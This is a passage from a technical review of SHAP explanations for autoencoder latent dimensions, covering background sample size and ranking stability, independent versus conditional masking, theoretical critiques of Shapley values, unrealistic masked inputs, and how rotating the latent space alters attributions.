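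On Merrick and Taly's view, if group C is in the background, part of the question is how this patient differs from the patients in group C, so the answer should change when the model treats group C differently. An analyst who doesn't care about that comparison can leave group C out. This argument works only if the analyst knows which groups are in the data and says which ones are in the background. Gajewski and colleagues warn that someone who reads a SHAP value as a description of how the model behaves near one patient will be misled.

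VARSHAP's attributions add up to a variance instead of the difference between two outputs, so they can't show whether a sensor raised or lowered a latent dimension. The published version also adds noise to each feature independently, which ignores correlations between features. In a comparison of eight method settings on three datasets, the best VARSHAP settings had an average rank of 3.39, only slightly better than the 3.74 of SHAP's kernel method with sampled data. The kernel method ranked first on three of the six measures of faithfulness to the model, and VARSHAP's lead came mostly from measures of stability and simplicity. VARSHAP is a reasonable choice for questions about local sensitivity, but an engineer who wants to know how a fault differs from normal operation still needs normal rows to compare it with.

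### Variation between random backgrounds

Once the analyst has decided which rows are eligible, there are usually too many to use them all. A random sample adds error, and Merrick and Taly's breakdown makes the error easy to estimate. Each attribution is an average over background rows, so its 95% confidence interval is approximately

φᵢ ± 1.96 × sᵢ/√n

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's attributions over the n rows. In the bicycle model, a sample of 100 rows gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set as the background, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. With 100 rows, the analyst couldn't even have been sure of the sign.

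Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured the same kind of error by repeatedly drawing new backgrounds. They trained a small neural network on MIMIC-III records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions to predict deaths in hospital from 21 measurements. They then drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 rows, and explained the same 13,476 admissions each time with SHAP's deep explainer. For age, the variance of the SHAP values, summed over patients, fell from 153 with 100 rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. This is close to what the formula implies, which is that ten times as many rows should cut the variance by a factor of about ten.

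The rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters and measured how closely each quarter's membership agreed between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement rose from 0.868 with 100 rows to 0.924 with 1,000. A stricter score, which also required neighbouring variables to appear in the same order, rose from 0.432 to 0.644. The middle of the ranking was the least stable. With 100 rows, agreement on membership was 0.903 in the top quarter and 0.950 in the bottom quarter, but 0.787 and 0.832 in the two middle quarters.

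Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, using four tabular datasets and five kinds of model, from decision trees to transformers. For each trained model, they explained the same test rows five times, each time with a different background of 100 rows, and compared every pair of runs. The runs looked almost identical by the usual measure of distance between two lists of numbers, but the order of the features was much less stable. The table shows the results for a transformer with randomly drawn backgrounds.

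| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top features | Test rows whose top feature changed at least once in five runs | Pairs of runs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

Give Me Some Credit has ten features, few enough for the explainer to evaluate every coalition, so the background rows should account for nearly all the variation there. German Credit has 16 features, and the random choice of coalitions added to the differences. Increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with a different top three on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%.

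A fifth dataset, on heart arrhythmia, had 278 features, closer to the input size of an industrial autoencoder. The top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs, and the top three in 78% to 84%. Those figures probably overstate the effect of the background, because the explainer could sample only 1,024 coalitions and kept only ten features in each explanation.

Hentschel found much less variation in a network that classifies small images of digits. When only the 100 random background images changed, attributions differed between runs by about 10% of their typical size, and two runs shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels. The amount of variation depends on the model and the data, so an analyst can't rely on a figure from someone else's study.

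Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the random rows with cluster centres made explanations consistent but not accurate. On Give Me Some Credit, they compared the explanations with ones that used the full training data as the background. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from that reference in 89% of cases with cluster centres, but in only 6% with random rows. Repeating the calculation can't correct for this, because the centres form a background with a different mix of readings.

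Conditional masking was somewhat more stable in their test. For two neural networks on the Diabetes data, pairs of runs disagreed on the top feature 5.2% and 5.8% of the time under conditional masking, and 7.1% and 9.0% under independent masking. The top three features matched in an average of 84% of pairs under conditional masking and 77% under independent masking. However, conditional masking used all 313 training rows every time, while independent masking used a new sample of 100. When independent masking used all 313 rows in the main experiment, its disagreement rates rounded to zero. The advantage of conditional masking therefore probably came from using more data rather than from respecting correlations.

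### The first k rows

Using the first k rows of a table as the background gives the same attributions on every run, even when they are wrong, so the result can look more reliable than it is. Many industrial tables are sorted by time, batch or product, so the first rows may all come from one week or one machine setting. Suppose a table has 500 rows of (0, 0) followed by 500 rows of (1, 0). For the rectified unit at (1, 1), the first 100 rows give attributions of 0.5 and 0.5, and the last 100 give 0 and 1. A random 100 rows would give about 0.25 and 0.75, the values for the full table, with a 95% margin of about 0.05.

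Ghahramani and Zhou describe the background for CLAIRE as a representative subset of the training data. The first rows of a table fit that description if the data were shuffled beforehand, as they normally are in a random split into training and test sets, but not if the rows are still in their original order. Shuffling the eligible rows before taking any is safest. Passing the whole table to SHAP's Independent masker also works, because the masker draws its own random sample when the table has more rows than its limit.

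### Choosing the number of rows

An analyst can find out how many rows a particular encoder needs by repeating the calculation and comparing the results.

1. Write down the question and decide which rows are eligible, such as all rows from normal operation. Check that a random sample of them covers the relevant dates, machines and products.
2. Draw five random backgrounds of 100 rows each. Explain the same test rows with each background, keeping the encoder and the random feature orders fixed.
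3. For each latent dimension of interest, compare the baselines, the mean absolute SHAP values and the top features across the five runs.
4. If they differ too much, raise the masker's limit, use four times as many rows, and repeat.

Four times as many rows should halve the error. If a score has a standard deviation of s across runs with n rows, the analyst needs about n × (s/t)² rows to reduce that standard deviation to t. For example, if a sensor's score has a standard deviation of 0.002 with 100 rows and the analyst wants 0.0005, the background needs about 1,600 rows. If fewer rows than that are eligible, the analyst can use all of them. Some scores in CLAIRE's ranking for the semiconductor data were so close that a small error could have changed their order.

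All the test rows share the same background, so an unrepresentative background sample can push their attributions in the same direction. Averaging over more test rows won't remove this error, so explaining more rows is not a substitute for a larger background.

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background rows. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics card to compute attributions once for 9,000 people with 100 background rows, so it makes sense to try the check on a few dozen test rows first. One set of runs covers every latent dimension, but some dimensions may need more background rows than others.

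When there isn't enough computing time for the ranking to settle, the analyst can report how much it varies. Hwang and colleagues suggest listing a feature as stable if it ranks in the top three in at least four of five runs. In their example, the transformer classed a loan applicant as a bad risk with 94% confidence, but the amount of credit requested ranked anywhere from first to sixth across runs, and no feature met the standard.

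## The case against reading Shapley values as a model's reasoning

Some critics say that Shapley values don't describe how a model works, even when the analyst has settled on a masker, chosen a background that fits the question, and used enough rows for the attributions to stabilize. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argued that both ways of hiding features are faulty, and Chen and colleagues replied that each is meaningful in its proper context. Their reply doesn't address the paper's objection to Shapley values themselves, which is that they divide the output into one amount per feature even when the features act only in combination.

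### Products and sums

Let z = x₁x₂, where the two readings are independent and each averages zero. As in the earlier multiplication example, the value is zero until both readings are known, so they share the output equally under either kind of masking:

φ₁ = φ₂ = ½x₁x₂

At both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), z is 1 and each sensor gets ½. But at (10, 0.1), raising the first reading by 1 adds 0.1 to z, while raising the second by 1 adds 10. The paper shows that Shapley values always split a product of independent features centred on zero equally among them, however many there are and however different their sizes.

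The attributions also don't show whether the latent dimension is a product or a sum. The latent dimension (x₁ + x₂)/2 also gives each sensor ½ at (1, 1). If the first sensor fails and reads 0, the sum drops to 0.5 but the product drops to 0. An engineer therefore can't tell from the attributions whether one failed sensor could reduce z to 0.

The paper traces the problem to the linearity property, which it says game theorists have called "mathematically convenient". Without it, other rules for dividing credit would qualify, including one that gives an equal share to every feature that has any effect. That rule would be useless for a linear model, and the paper argues that Shapley values are just as uninformative for products of features.

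The usual reply is to report interactions as well. For two features, the Shapley interaction index is

I₁₂ = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

This measures how much more the two readings contribute together than the sum of their separate contributions. At (1, 1) it is 1 for the product and 0 for the sum, which distinguishes the two. With more features, the index averages this difference over coalitions of the others. The drawback is that it produces too many results, since 500 sensors form 124,750 pairs for each latent dimension and more than 20 million groups of three. The index also depends on the masker. For z = x₁ and two sensors with correlation 0.8, it is 0 at (1, 1) under independent masking but −0.8 under conditional masking, although that encoder has no interactions. It is negative because the two readings carry overlapping information.

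Independent masking allows a check that takes less work. If a latent dimension has no interactions, every row with the same reading on a sensor gets the same attribution for that sensor, so different attributions at the same reading indicate an interaction. The pattern that Ghahramani and Zhou interpreted as an interaction between features 13 and 26 is weaker evidence, because it would also appear if the two sensors tended to rise together.

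### Rising, falling or flat

A feature can have a positive attribution even when raising it would lower the output, though people often take a positive attribution to mean the opposite. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives a simple example, the model 2 − (x − 1)² with a standard normal input. Its average output is 0, so at x = 1, where the output is 2, the feature has an attribution of 2. The output peaks at x = 1, so any change in x lowers it.

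Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem covers any method that is both "complete" and "linear", including SHAP with independent masking. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output minus the average output over the background. "Linear" is narrower here than in Shapley's theorem. It means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

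To apply the theorem, choose a test row, a feature, and a range of values around that feature's current reading. Then choose two ways the output might behave as the feature moves through the range, such as rising and falling. An analyst has to work out from the attributions which of the two a model does. If p₀ is the chance of a correct answer for the hardest model of the first kind, and p₁ is the chance for the hardest model of the second kind, then

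p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so the attributions aren't guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem requires some of the background to lie outside the chosen range. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine the chosen behavior inside the range with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. Ordinary neural networks with rectified linear units meet this condition.

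An example with one sensor shows why. Suppose the sensor's test reading is 0, and its background readings are −2 in half the rows and 2 in the other half. The three encoders below all give z = 0 at the test reading. Outside the range from −1 to 1, each encoder's output follows a straight line on each side to the values shown.

| Encoder | From −1 to 1 | z at −2 | z at 2 | Background average | Attribution |
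|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | z = x (rising) | −2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | z = −x (falling) | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| C | z = 0 (flat) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The proof uses the same idea. Changing a model's output far from the test row changes the background average, and therefore the attribution, but not the model's behavior near that row.

The theorem doesn't cover conditional masking, because conditional masking isn't linear in this sense. For example, when z = x₁, it gives credit to the unused second sensor. But with only one sensor, the two kinds of masking are identical, so these three encoders are a problem for both.

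The theorem matters to a loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help, or to a hospital checking whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival, an inference the theorem doesn't support.

Other uses are unaffected. An attribution is still a correct share of the difference between an output and the background average. Under independent masking, a nonzero attribution still proves that the encoder uses the sensor somewhere, as encoder C does for readings below −1 or above 1. The theorem concerns the worst case in a large class of models, so an analyst who knows that a latent dimension is linear can work out its weights from the attributions and the background means. SHAP meets both of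 the theorem's requirements, and the result limits what an analyst can infer from it. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

Trained networks might be easier to interpret than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded whether higher values raised the output and whether the output responded much. SHAP was little better than guessing at predicting these results in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

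They suggest running the model on the changed inputs and checking the output. If the output can change no faster than the feature does, and the analyst wants to detect a change of at least 0.01 as the feature moves by 0.05, their formula implies that five runs at random values would detect it more than 90% of the time. For an encoder with 500 sensors, trying 20 values of each takes 10,000 runs per test row, about a tenth as many as one forward-and-back pass of the permutation explainer with 100 background rows. The results also show directly whether each latent dimension rises, falls or stays flat. But changing one sensor at a time misses some interactions. For example, if z = x₁x₂ and both sensors are at 0, changing either one alone has no effect. Searching ten features jointly, with the same thresholds, would take about 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of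 features.

### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features guarantees a prediction if fixing them at their current values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed. The paper found classifiers with yes-or-no inputs in which Shapley values rank some irrelevant features above relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that this can happen with any number of inputs, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) includes functions in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. These proofs show that such functions exist, but not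 how often training produces them.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a small example with two features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so the first feature is relevant and the second is irrelevant. Their value function is the expected output given the known features, with all four rows equally likely. The features are independent, so both kinds of masking agree. The values are v(∅) = 0.75, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1.25 and v({1,2}) = 1, which give

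φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The relevant feature gets nothing and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

Comparing (1, 1) with each background row separately explains part of this. The first feature's attribution is 0.5 against (0, 0), −0.5 against (0, 1), and 0 against the other two rows, so its overall attribution of zero is an average of opposite effects. The second feature's credit is harder to defend because it comes entirely from the comparison with (0, 0), in the order where x₂ changes first. That change raises the output from −0.5 to 1.5 at (0, 1), which is neither the input being explained nor the background row in that comparison.

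The attributions do explain why the output is 1 instead of the average, 0.75, and learning that x₂ = 1 does raise the expected output. But this doesn't help a reader who takes the first feature's zero attribution to mean that the feature played no part.

The problem can also occur in models with real-valued inputs, not just yes-or-no ones. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous model of two real-valued features, where outputs within a small tolerance count as the same. The relevant feature gets a Shapley value of 0, while the irrelevant feature gets 0.5.

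### Corrected scores

The critics' view of what has gone wrong has changed. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole idea of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". By 2024, Létoffé and colleagues were blaming only the value function. One of their replacements is

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output, and 0 otherwise

In the small example, this gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. They proved that a feature's score is zero exactly when it is irrelevant. They also tried a change that needs less computation. It keeps the usual averaging but replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the original prediction and 0 if it doesn't. On six small decision trees from their earlier work, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for between 4 and 15 inputs per tree. The modified version never did,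 but this isn't guaranteed in general.

The corrected scores lose information that an analyst would probably want. They are never negative, so they can't show that a sensor lowered z, and they don't reflect the size of each effect. Suppose z = 10x₁ + x₂, both readings range from 0 to 1, and changes in z of up to 0.5 count as no change. At (1, 1), fixing either reading alone still lets z change by more than 0.5, so both are needed and each scores ½. If all readings in the range are equally likely, the ordinary SHAP values are 5 and 0.5, which reflect the tenfold difference in weight.

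The corrected scores can also be hard to compute. For some classes of logical circuit, they are NP-hard to compute exactly, even though exact ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time. For complex models, the tool nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. With continuous sensor readings, this check can fail in the same way as conditioning on the raw data. If no other row shares a value with the test row, any single sensor passes by default, and all the sensors get equal scores.

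In their 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. They report "essentially no correlation". This fits the handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0, but not the iris flower dataset, where it was 0.84. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings of studies that relied on SHAP. The low overlap is a reason to check how those studies interpreted their attributions, but it doesn't show that SHAP miscalculated them, because the two tools measure different things.

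### Which kind of irrelevance?

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that researchers shouldn't benchmark two methods against each other unless both use the same notion of an irrelevant feature. A feature might be irrelevant because changing it doesn't change the model's output, because it carries no information about the outcome, because predictions could be just as good without it, or because intervening on it in the world has no effect. For z = x₁, the second sensor is irrelevant in the first sense but not in the second. They also distinguish between having no effect anywhere and having no effect near a particular input. Encoder C's sensor has no effect near the test reading but has one farther away.

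This supports the view that a SHAP value can correctly answer a narrow question, but stating the question precisely doesn't guarantee an answer with every property an analyst might want. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that some can be predicted almost exactly from others. Suppose two sensors are near-copies, and one training run produces an encoder that relies on the first while another produces one that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each encoder has to change between runs, while a stable ranking must either misdescribe one of the encoders or be incomplete because it leaves the two sensors unordered.

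The defence also depends on people understanding what SHAP values measure. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* cites a study of data scientists in which many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. It also cites fieldwork at a company where managers judged a model useful because the features it weighted most heavily matched their expectations.

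## Does the encoder's behaviour on unrealistic inputs count?

Conditional masking avoids the unrealistic mixtures of rows that independent masking creates. This is an advantage only if the analyst's question doesn't depend on how the encoder behaves on those mixtures.

### How unrealistic the inputs get

Masking can combine two ordinary rows into a very unusual one. For the two standardised sensors with correlation 0.8, suppose the test row is (2, 2) and the background row is (−1, −1). If only the first reading is known, the masker takes the second from the background row and returns (2, −1). Neither reading is unusual by itself, but they differ by 3, which is nearly five times the standard deviation of the difference between the sensors (0.63).

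The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a row lies from the centre of the data, allowing for correlation. For two standardised sensors with correlation ρ it is

d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the readings are normally distributed, a fraction exp(−d²/2) of real rows lie at least that far out.

| Input | Squared distance | Real rows at least this far out |
|---|---|---|
| Test row (2, 2) | 4.4 | 11% |
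| Background row (−1, −1) | 1.1 | 57% |
| Masked input (2, −1) | 22.8 | about 1 in 90,000 |

This mixture is extreme, but milder cases are common. If the test row and the background row are both chosen at random, about 19% of the mixtures fall outside the boundary that encloses 99% of real rows. Unrealistic mixtures become more common with more sensors. If a table has ten such pairs, unrelated to one another, and a coalition contains one sensor from each, at least one pair will fall outside its own 99% boundary in about 88% of mixtures, compared with about 10% of real rows.

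Sarpong and Commey call a model's output on unrealistic inputs extrapolation, and they point out that the same problem affects tests of explanations. Researchers often delete the top-ranked features to see how much the output changes, but it may change because the altered input is unrealistic, not because those features were important.

### Two encoders that agree on every real row

If two sensors always agree, the encoders z = x₁ and z = x₂ give the same output on all real data, but only conditional masking gives them the same attributions. At (2, 2), with readings that average zero, conditional masking gives each sensor an attribution of 1, while independent masking gives the full 2 to the sensor that the encoder uses.

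If the first sensor later fails and sticks at 0, the output of the encoder z = x₁ drops from 2 to 0, while the output of z = x₂ stays at 2. The attributions from independent masking predict both results. Someone who read the conditional attributions as predictions would wrongly expect each output to drop by 1.

The even split is more useful to an engineer who wants to use the latent dimension to learn about the machine. If both sensors measure the temperature of the same bearing, both encoders track that temperature, and either reading is enough to work out z. This interpretation holds only as long as the two readings agree.

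So behaviour on unrealistic inputs counts if the encoder might receive such inputs, and a broken sensor is a common cause. But of the coalitions that independent masking creates, only those with one or a few hidden features resemble a sensor failure, because a single failure changes one reading and leaves the others consistent with each other. With 500 sensors, a coalition halfway through a random order takes 250 readings from one row and 250 from another, which no ordinary fault would do. An engineer who is worried about a particular sensor could instead run the encoder with that reading stuck.

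There is also a question of trust, because someone can alter a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs without changing its ordinary predictions.

### Compromise value functions

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, proposed weighting each output by how common its input is. With a single reference row b, and p for the probability density of the data, their value function is

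v(S) = f(x on S, b off S) × p(x on S, b off S)

The density at (2, −1) is close to zero, so the encoder's output there has almost no influence. This value function has been proved to be the only one that meets a list of requirements, including a form of robustness. Robustness here means that if the difference between two models, multiplied by the density, is small everywhere, the difference between their value functions is also small.

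Masking with a single reference row fails this requirement, and so does conditional masking, though less obviously. If the known reading is very rare, such as x₂ = 5, every row that matches it is also rare, so v({2}) depends entirely on what the encoder does far from most of the data.

But attributions weighted by density no longer explain the encoder's output. For z = x₁ at (2, 2), with (−1, −1) as the reference row, ordinary masking gives the two sensors attributions of 3 and 0, while weighting by density gives each about 0.105. The second sensor gets credit because the density depends on it, even though the encoder ignores it. The attributions also no longer add up to the difference between two latent values. In a more extreme example from Taufiq and colleagues, the output is exp(x₁²/2) and the features are independent and standard normal. The density then cancels x₁ completely, so the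 only feature the model uses gets an attribution of zero.

An image experiment by Yeh and colleagues fits this criticism. They removed the top-ranked pixels from photographs and measured the area under the curve of the model's output, where a smaller area is better. Their method scored 0.549, worse than the 0.504 for ordinary masking with a single reference. It did better, at 0.207 against 0.270, only when they multiplied the output by the density.

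The 2023 compromise by Taufiq and colleagues leaves the output unchanged but averages it only over filled-in rows inside a realistic region. They proved that this method is the closest to independent masking among those that average the output over some distribution and don't depend on the model's behaviour outside the region.

They tested it on 500 rows of data from two sensors with a correlation of 0.85, using a model that simply outputs the first sensor's value, x₁. Independent masking never ranked the unused second sensor first. The compromise did so for 4% of rows, and conditional masking for more than 30%. They then added 5x₂ to the model's output, but only outside a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data. Independent masking now ranked the second sensor first for more than half of the rows, although the model's output was unchanged on nearly all real data. The compromise did so for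 about 10%, the lowest rate of any method they tried.

That is a good result for moderately correlated data. The method is less convincing when the realistic region is very thin, a limitation the paper acknowledges. If two sensors always agree, the region shrinks to a line. Knowing either reading then leaves only one admissible value for the other, so v({1}) and v({2}) both equal z, and each sensor gets half the credit. The compromise is then the same as conditional masking, in the case where the two masking methods disagree most. Autoencoders are built for data that lie close to a thin region, so this limitation matters more for them than for most models.

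### Repairing the masked inputs

Some unrealistic inputs break a rule that an analyst could write down. *RelShap*, by Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, uses such rules to restrict the filled-in rows. In one example, a loan model's inputs include an applicant's age and life stage. Age determines life stage, so once the age is known to be 35, the method sets the life stage to "middle" instead of taking "older" from a background row. For one rejected applicant, this reduced the attribution to life stage from 0.23 to 0 and made age the top feature.

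The paper also includes a controlled test with only those two inputs, age and life stage. The model returns 1 for people over 50 and 0 for everyone else, plus an arbitrary amount if the two inputs are inconsistent, which never happens in real data. Independent masking produced inconsistent inputs in 31.8% of coalitions, so its attribution to life stage grew with the arbitrary amount. Conditional masking produced them in 4.8%, the restricted-region method in 5.1%, and *RelShap* in none. Only *RelShap* always gave age the larger attribution.

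This counts less against conditional masking than it seems to. An exact conditional calculation would never break the rule, and in this test it could never rank life stage strictly above age. The error must come from the estimated distribution or the handling of ties.

On nine datasets, between 64% and 74% of coalitions broke at least one dependency between columns on average, so the problem is widespread in tables with derived columns. Many sensor tables have such columns, for example a temperature difference stored next to the two temperatures. However, the method assumes its rules are correct, so a rule that holds by accident in a small dataset would distort the attributions. It also does not address (2, −1), because a correlation of 0.8 is not a rule. If two sensors always agree, each determines the other, and the credit is again split evenly.

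In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models that look for attacks in network traffic. Their rules for a valid input require, for instance, that the longest packet be at least as long as the average one, and that fields specific to the TCP protocol be zero for other traffic. They proved that two models that agree on every valid input get identical explanations if the explanation method runs them only on valid inputs. Any score for judging the explanations is also identical if it too uses only valid inputs.

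The experiments give less support for repairing SHAP's inputs in particular. The study repaired masked inputs only for the kernel explainer, while the tree and deep explainers received just a background of harmless traffic. Averaged over four datasets, SHAP's score for agreement with a neural network barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. The score for LIME, which fits a simple model to outputs near one input, fell from 0.28 to −0.07. The study changed sampling and repairs together, so it can't separate their effects, and it didn't measure how often ordinary masking broke the rules.

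El-Mahmoud and colleagues also distinguish between inputs that obey the rules, inputs that are plausible given the data, and inputs that actual traffic could have produced. An analyst could make the same distinctions for sensor data. For example, the input (2, −1) obeys every rule, and although it is very implausible, a faulty sensor could produce it.

### What an autoencoder can add

Two features of autoencoders bear on this dispute, though what follows is reasoning from how they work, not an experimental result about SHAP.

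A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct clean rows from corrupted ones, so training has shaped its encoder's behaviour on some inconsistent inputs. How much this helps depends on the corruption. Adding a little random noise to each reading would almost never produce (2, −1). Replacing 15% of the readings with values from other rows is much closer to what a masker does, but with 500 sensors it would corrupt about 75 readings at a time and almost never more than 110. A coalition with 250 hidden sensors would still be unlike the training inputs.

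Denoising also changes the encoder being explained. An encoder that has learned to discount a reading inconsistent with the others will respond less to any single sensor, so its attributions would probably be spread more evenly across correlated sensors, even under independent masking.

The decoder is also useful, though most analysts set it aside before running SHAP. They could instead pass each masked input through the whole autoencoder and measure the reconstruction error. The linear autoencoder that weights the two sensors equally reconstructs (2, −1) as (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 4.5. The average for real rows is 0.2, so analysts could easily tell that this input is unlike them.

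A low error is much weaker evidence. The same autoencoder rebuilds the point (10, 10) perfectly, although the point's squared distance from the centre of the data is 111. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that linear autoencoders always have such points arbitrarily far from the training data, and gave a similar example for a simple nonlinear autoencoder. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the same weakness and argues that an autoencoder for anomaly detection should learn the distribution of its data, not just minimise reconstruction error. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) notes that autoencoders can also rebuild anomalies that lie between groups of normal rows.

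Masking is unlikely to produce (10, 10), because every value it uses comes from a real row, but it can easily produce new combinations of normal groups. Suppose a factory makes three products with readings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). It records each reading twice, so a row for the second product is (1, 0, 1, 0). A linear autoencoder with two latent dimensions can rebuild all three products exactly. If the masker keeps the first and third readings of that row and takes the others from the third product, it returns (1, 1, 1, 1). The autoencoder rebuilds this row exactly too, although no product has these readings.

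Reconstruction error is therefore better for detecting unrealistic inputs than for confirming that inputs are realistic. An analyst could compare the error for every masked input with the errors for real rows. If most masked inputs have errors far above the range for real rows, the attributions depend heavily on extrapolation. Discarding those inputs would be a version of the restricted-region method, so sensors that the encoder ignores could again receive credit. Taufiq and colleagues used a variational autoencoder to define their region. The autoencoder's training score also penalises unusual latent values, which makes it a better guide than reconstruction error alone. Sarpong and Commey caution that any second model used to keep inputs realistic needs checking too.

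### Do more realistic inputs help people decide?

In the audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, conditional masking raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. If unrealistic inputs made explanations misleading in practice, people might have made better decisions with conditional masking. The participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets on subjects such as credit, maternal health and card fraud. For each case they saw a model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest attributions and a short text based on them. They then judged whether the case was risky and rated their confidence.

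The study assigned explanation types at random and kept the screen layout the same. Its statistical model accounted for differences between participants and the difficulty of each case. The table shows odds relative to seeing no explanation, so 1 means no effect.

| How the explanation hid features | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent masking, whole background rows | 0.76 | 1.11 |
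| Each column sampled separately | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Conditional masking | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Average value of each feature | 1.05 | 1.49 |

The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance, though the margins of error were too wide to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. More realistic inputs probably don't explain the extra confidence under conditional masking, because replacing hidden features with their averages ignores correlations yet raised confidence almost as much.

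The comparison was also somewhat unfair to conditional masking. To show explanations immediately, the study used neural networks trained to predict the Shapley values. The top feature they predicted matched the one from a fuller calculation 80% of the time for independent masking but only 63% for conditional masking. The models being explained were logistic regressions and boosted trees, which have no latent dimensions to interpret. The study also left out methods that restrict inputs to a learned realistic region, because they were too slow for live fraud review. These methods are the main compromise between the two kinds of masking, and they remain untested with human reviewers.

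## Is a single latent dimension a stable thing to explain?

Training determines which latent dimensions an autoencoder has, while the masker and the background affect how SHAP explains them. If retraining the same autoencoder produces different dimensions, an explanation of "dimension 5" applies only to the first training run.

### Rotation, sign and scale

Take two uncorrelated, standardised sensors and an autoencoder with two latent dimensions, z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂. This autoencoder compresses nothing, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The decoder copies the two numbers back, so reconstruction is perfect. Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees:

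u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

u₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

A decoder can undo the rotation by computing x₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and x₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2. Reconstruction is still perfect, so both encoders have the same loss.

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, describe the general case. Let W₁ be the encoder's weight matrix, W₂ the decoder's, and G any invertible matrix. Then

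(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) = W₂W₁

so replacing the encoder with GW₁ and the decoder with W₂G⁻¹ leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The same substitution works in a deep autoencoder if the encoder ends with a linear layer and the decoder begins with one, which is a common design.

Rotating the latent space rotates the attributions in the same way. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's attribution for u₁ is the sum of its attributions for z₁ and z₂, divided by √2, under both independent and conditional masking. The table shows the attributions at the point (2, 1).

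| Latent dimension | Value | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| z₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u₁ | 2.12 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| u₂ | −0.71 | −1.41 | 0.71 |

If the readings are normally distributed, the mean absolute SHAP values for z₁ are 0.80 for the first sensor and 0 for the second. For u₁, they are 0.56 for both sensors. An analyst would call z₁ "the first sensor" and u₁ "an even mixture", though the two autoencoders reconstruct the readings equally well.

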